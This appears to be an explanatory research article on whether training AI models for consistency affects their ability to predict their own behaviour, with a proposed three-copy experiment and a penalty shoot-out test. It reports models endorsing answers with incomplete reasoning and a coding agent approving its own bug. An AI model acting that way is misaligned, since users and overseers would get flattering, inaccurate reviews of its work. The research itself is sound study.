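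The comparison is observational, and the ten models differ in many other ways. Individual models did not clearly make more mistakes on the concepts they applied most consistently. Much of the link also came from one test, which checks whether a model will give and then endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig see the same failing in medical advice that is roughly right but omits when to seek urgent help. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could look consistent in many of the tests and also overlook its own errors. The researchers say more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency.

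The models in the study judged work they had already done and never said what they would do, so the study doesn't measure self-prediction. It still matters to developers who want to train for consistency, because a coding agent that misunderstands a task the same way when writing a program and when reviewing it will approve its own bug.

### An experiment that would test the tradeoff

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether training a model to be consistent makes it worse at predicting itself. *Self-CTRL* comes closest, but it used another model to make the predictions. Researchers could test this directly with three copies of one model. They would train the first to follow its own stated rules, give the second the same amount of training with a judge that never sees the rules, and train only the self-descriptions of the third. Before and after training, each copy would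 state how likely it was to refuse, ask or comply in several hundred situations left out of training. The researchers would compare each set of predictions with how the copy behaved at that stage.

Studies of this question would have to report more than accuracy. Suppose a copy of a model refuses half of all borderline requests before training and predicts its responses correctly 70% of the time. After training it refuses 95% of them, predicts refusal every time, and is right 95% of the time. The higher accuracy is useful to anyone planning around the model. But its predictions used to be 20 points more accurate than a constant guess, and now they are no more accurate than one. Accuracy rose because the model's behavior became more uniform, and its predictions don't identify the 5% of requests it won't refuse.

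Questions about small changes to a prompt would help to detect this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training models to predict how such changes would affect their behaviour. In one test, a model sees its answer to a question that came with a hint, and has to say whether the answer would change without the hint. A copy that had only learned to repeat a policy should do badly on edits that change its response.

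The experiment should also include situations where being predictable is a disadvantage, such as a simulated penalty shoot-out. The goalkeeper would see the model's stated odds for each direction and save every shot whose direction it guessed correctly. A model that had learned always to do what it said might never score, because it would say it was going to shoot left and then shoot left.
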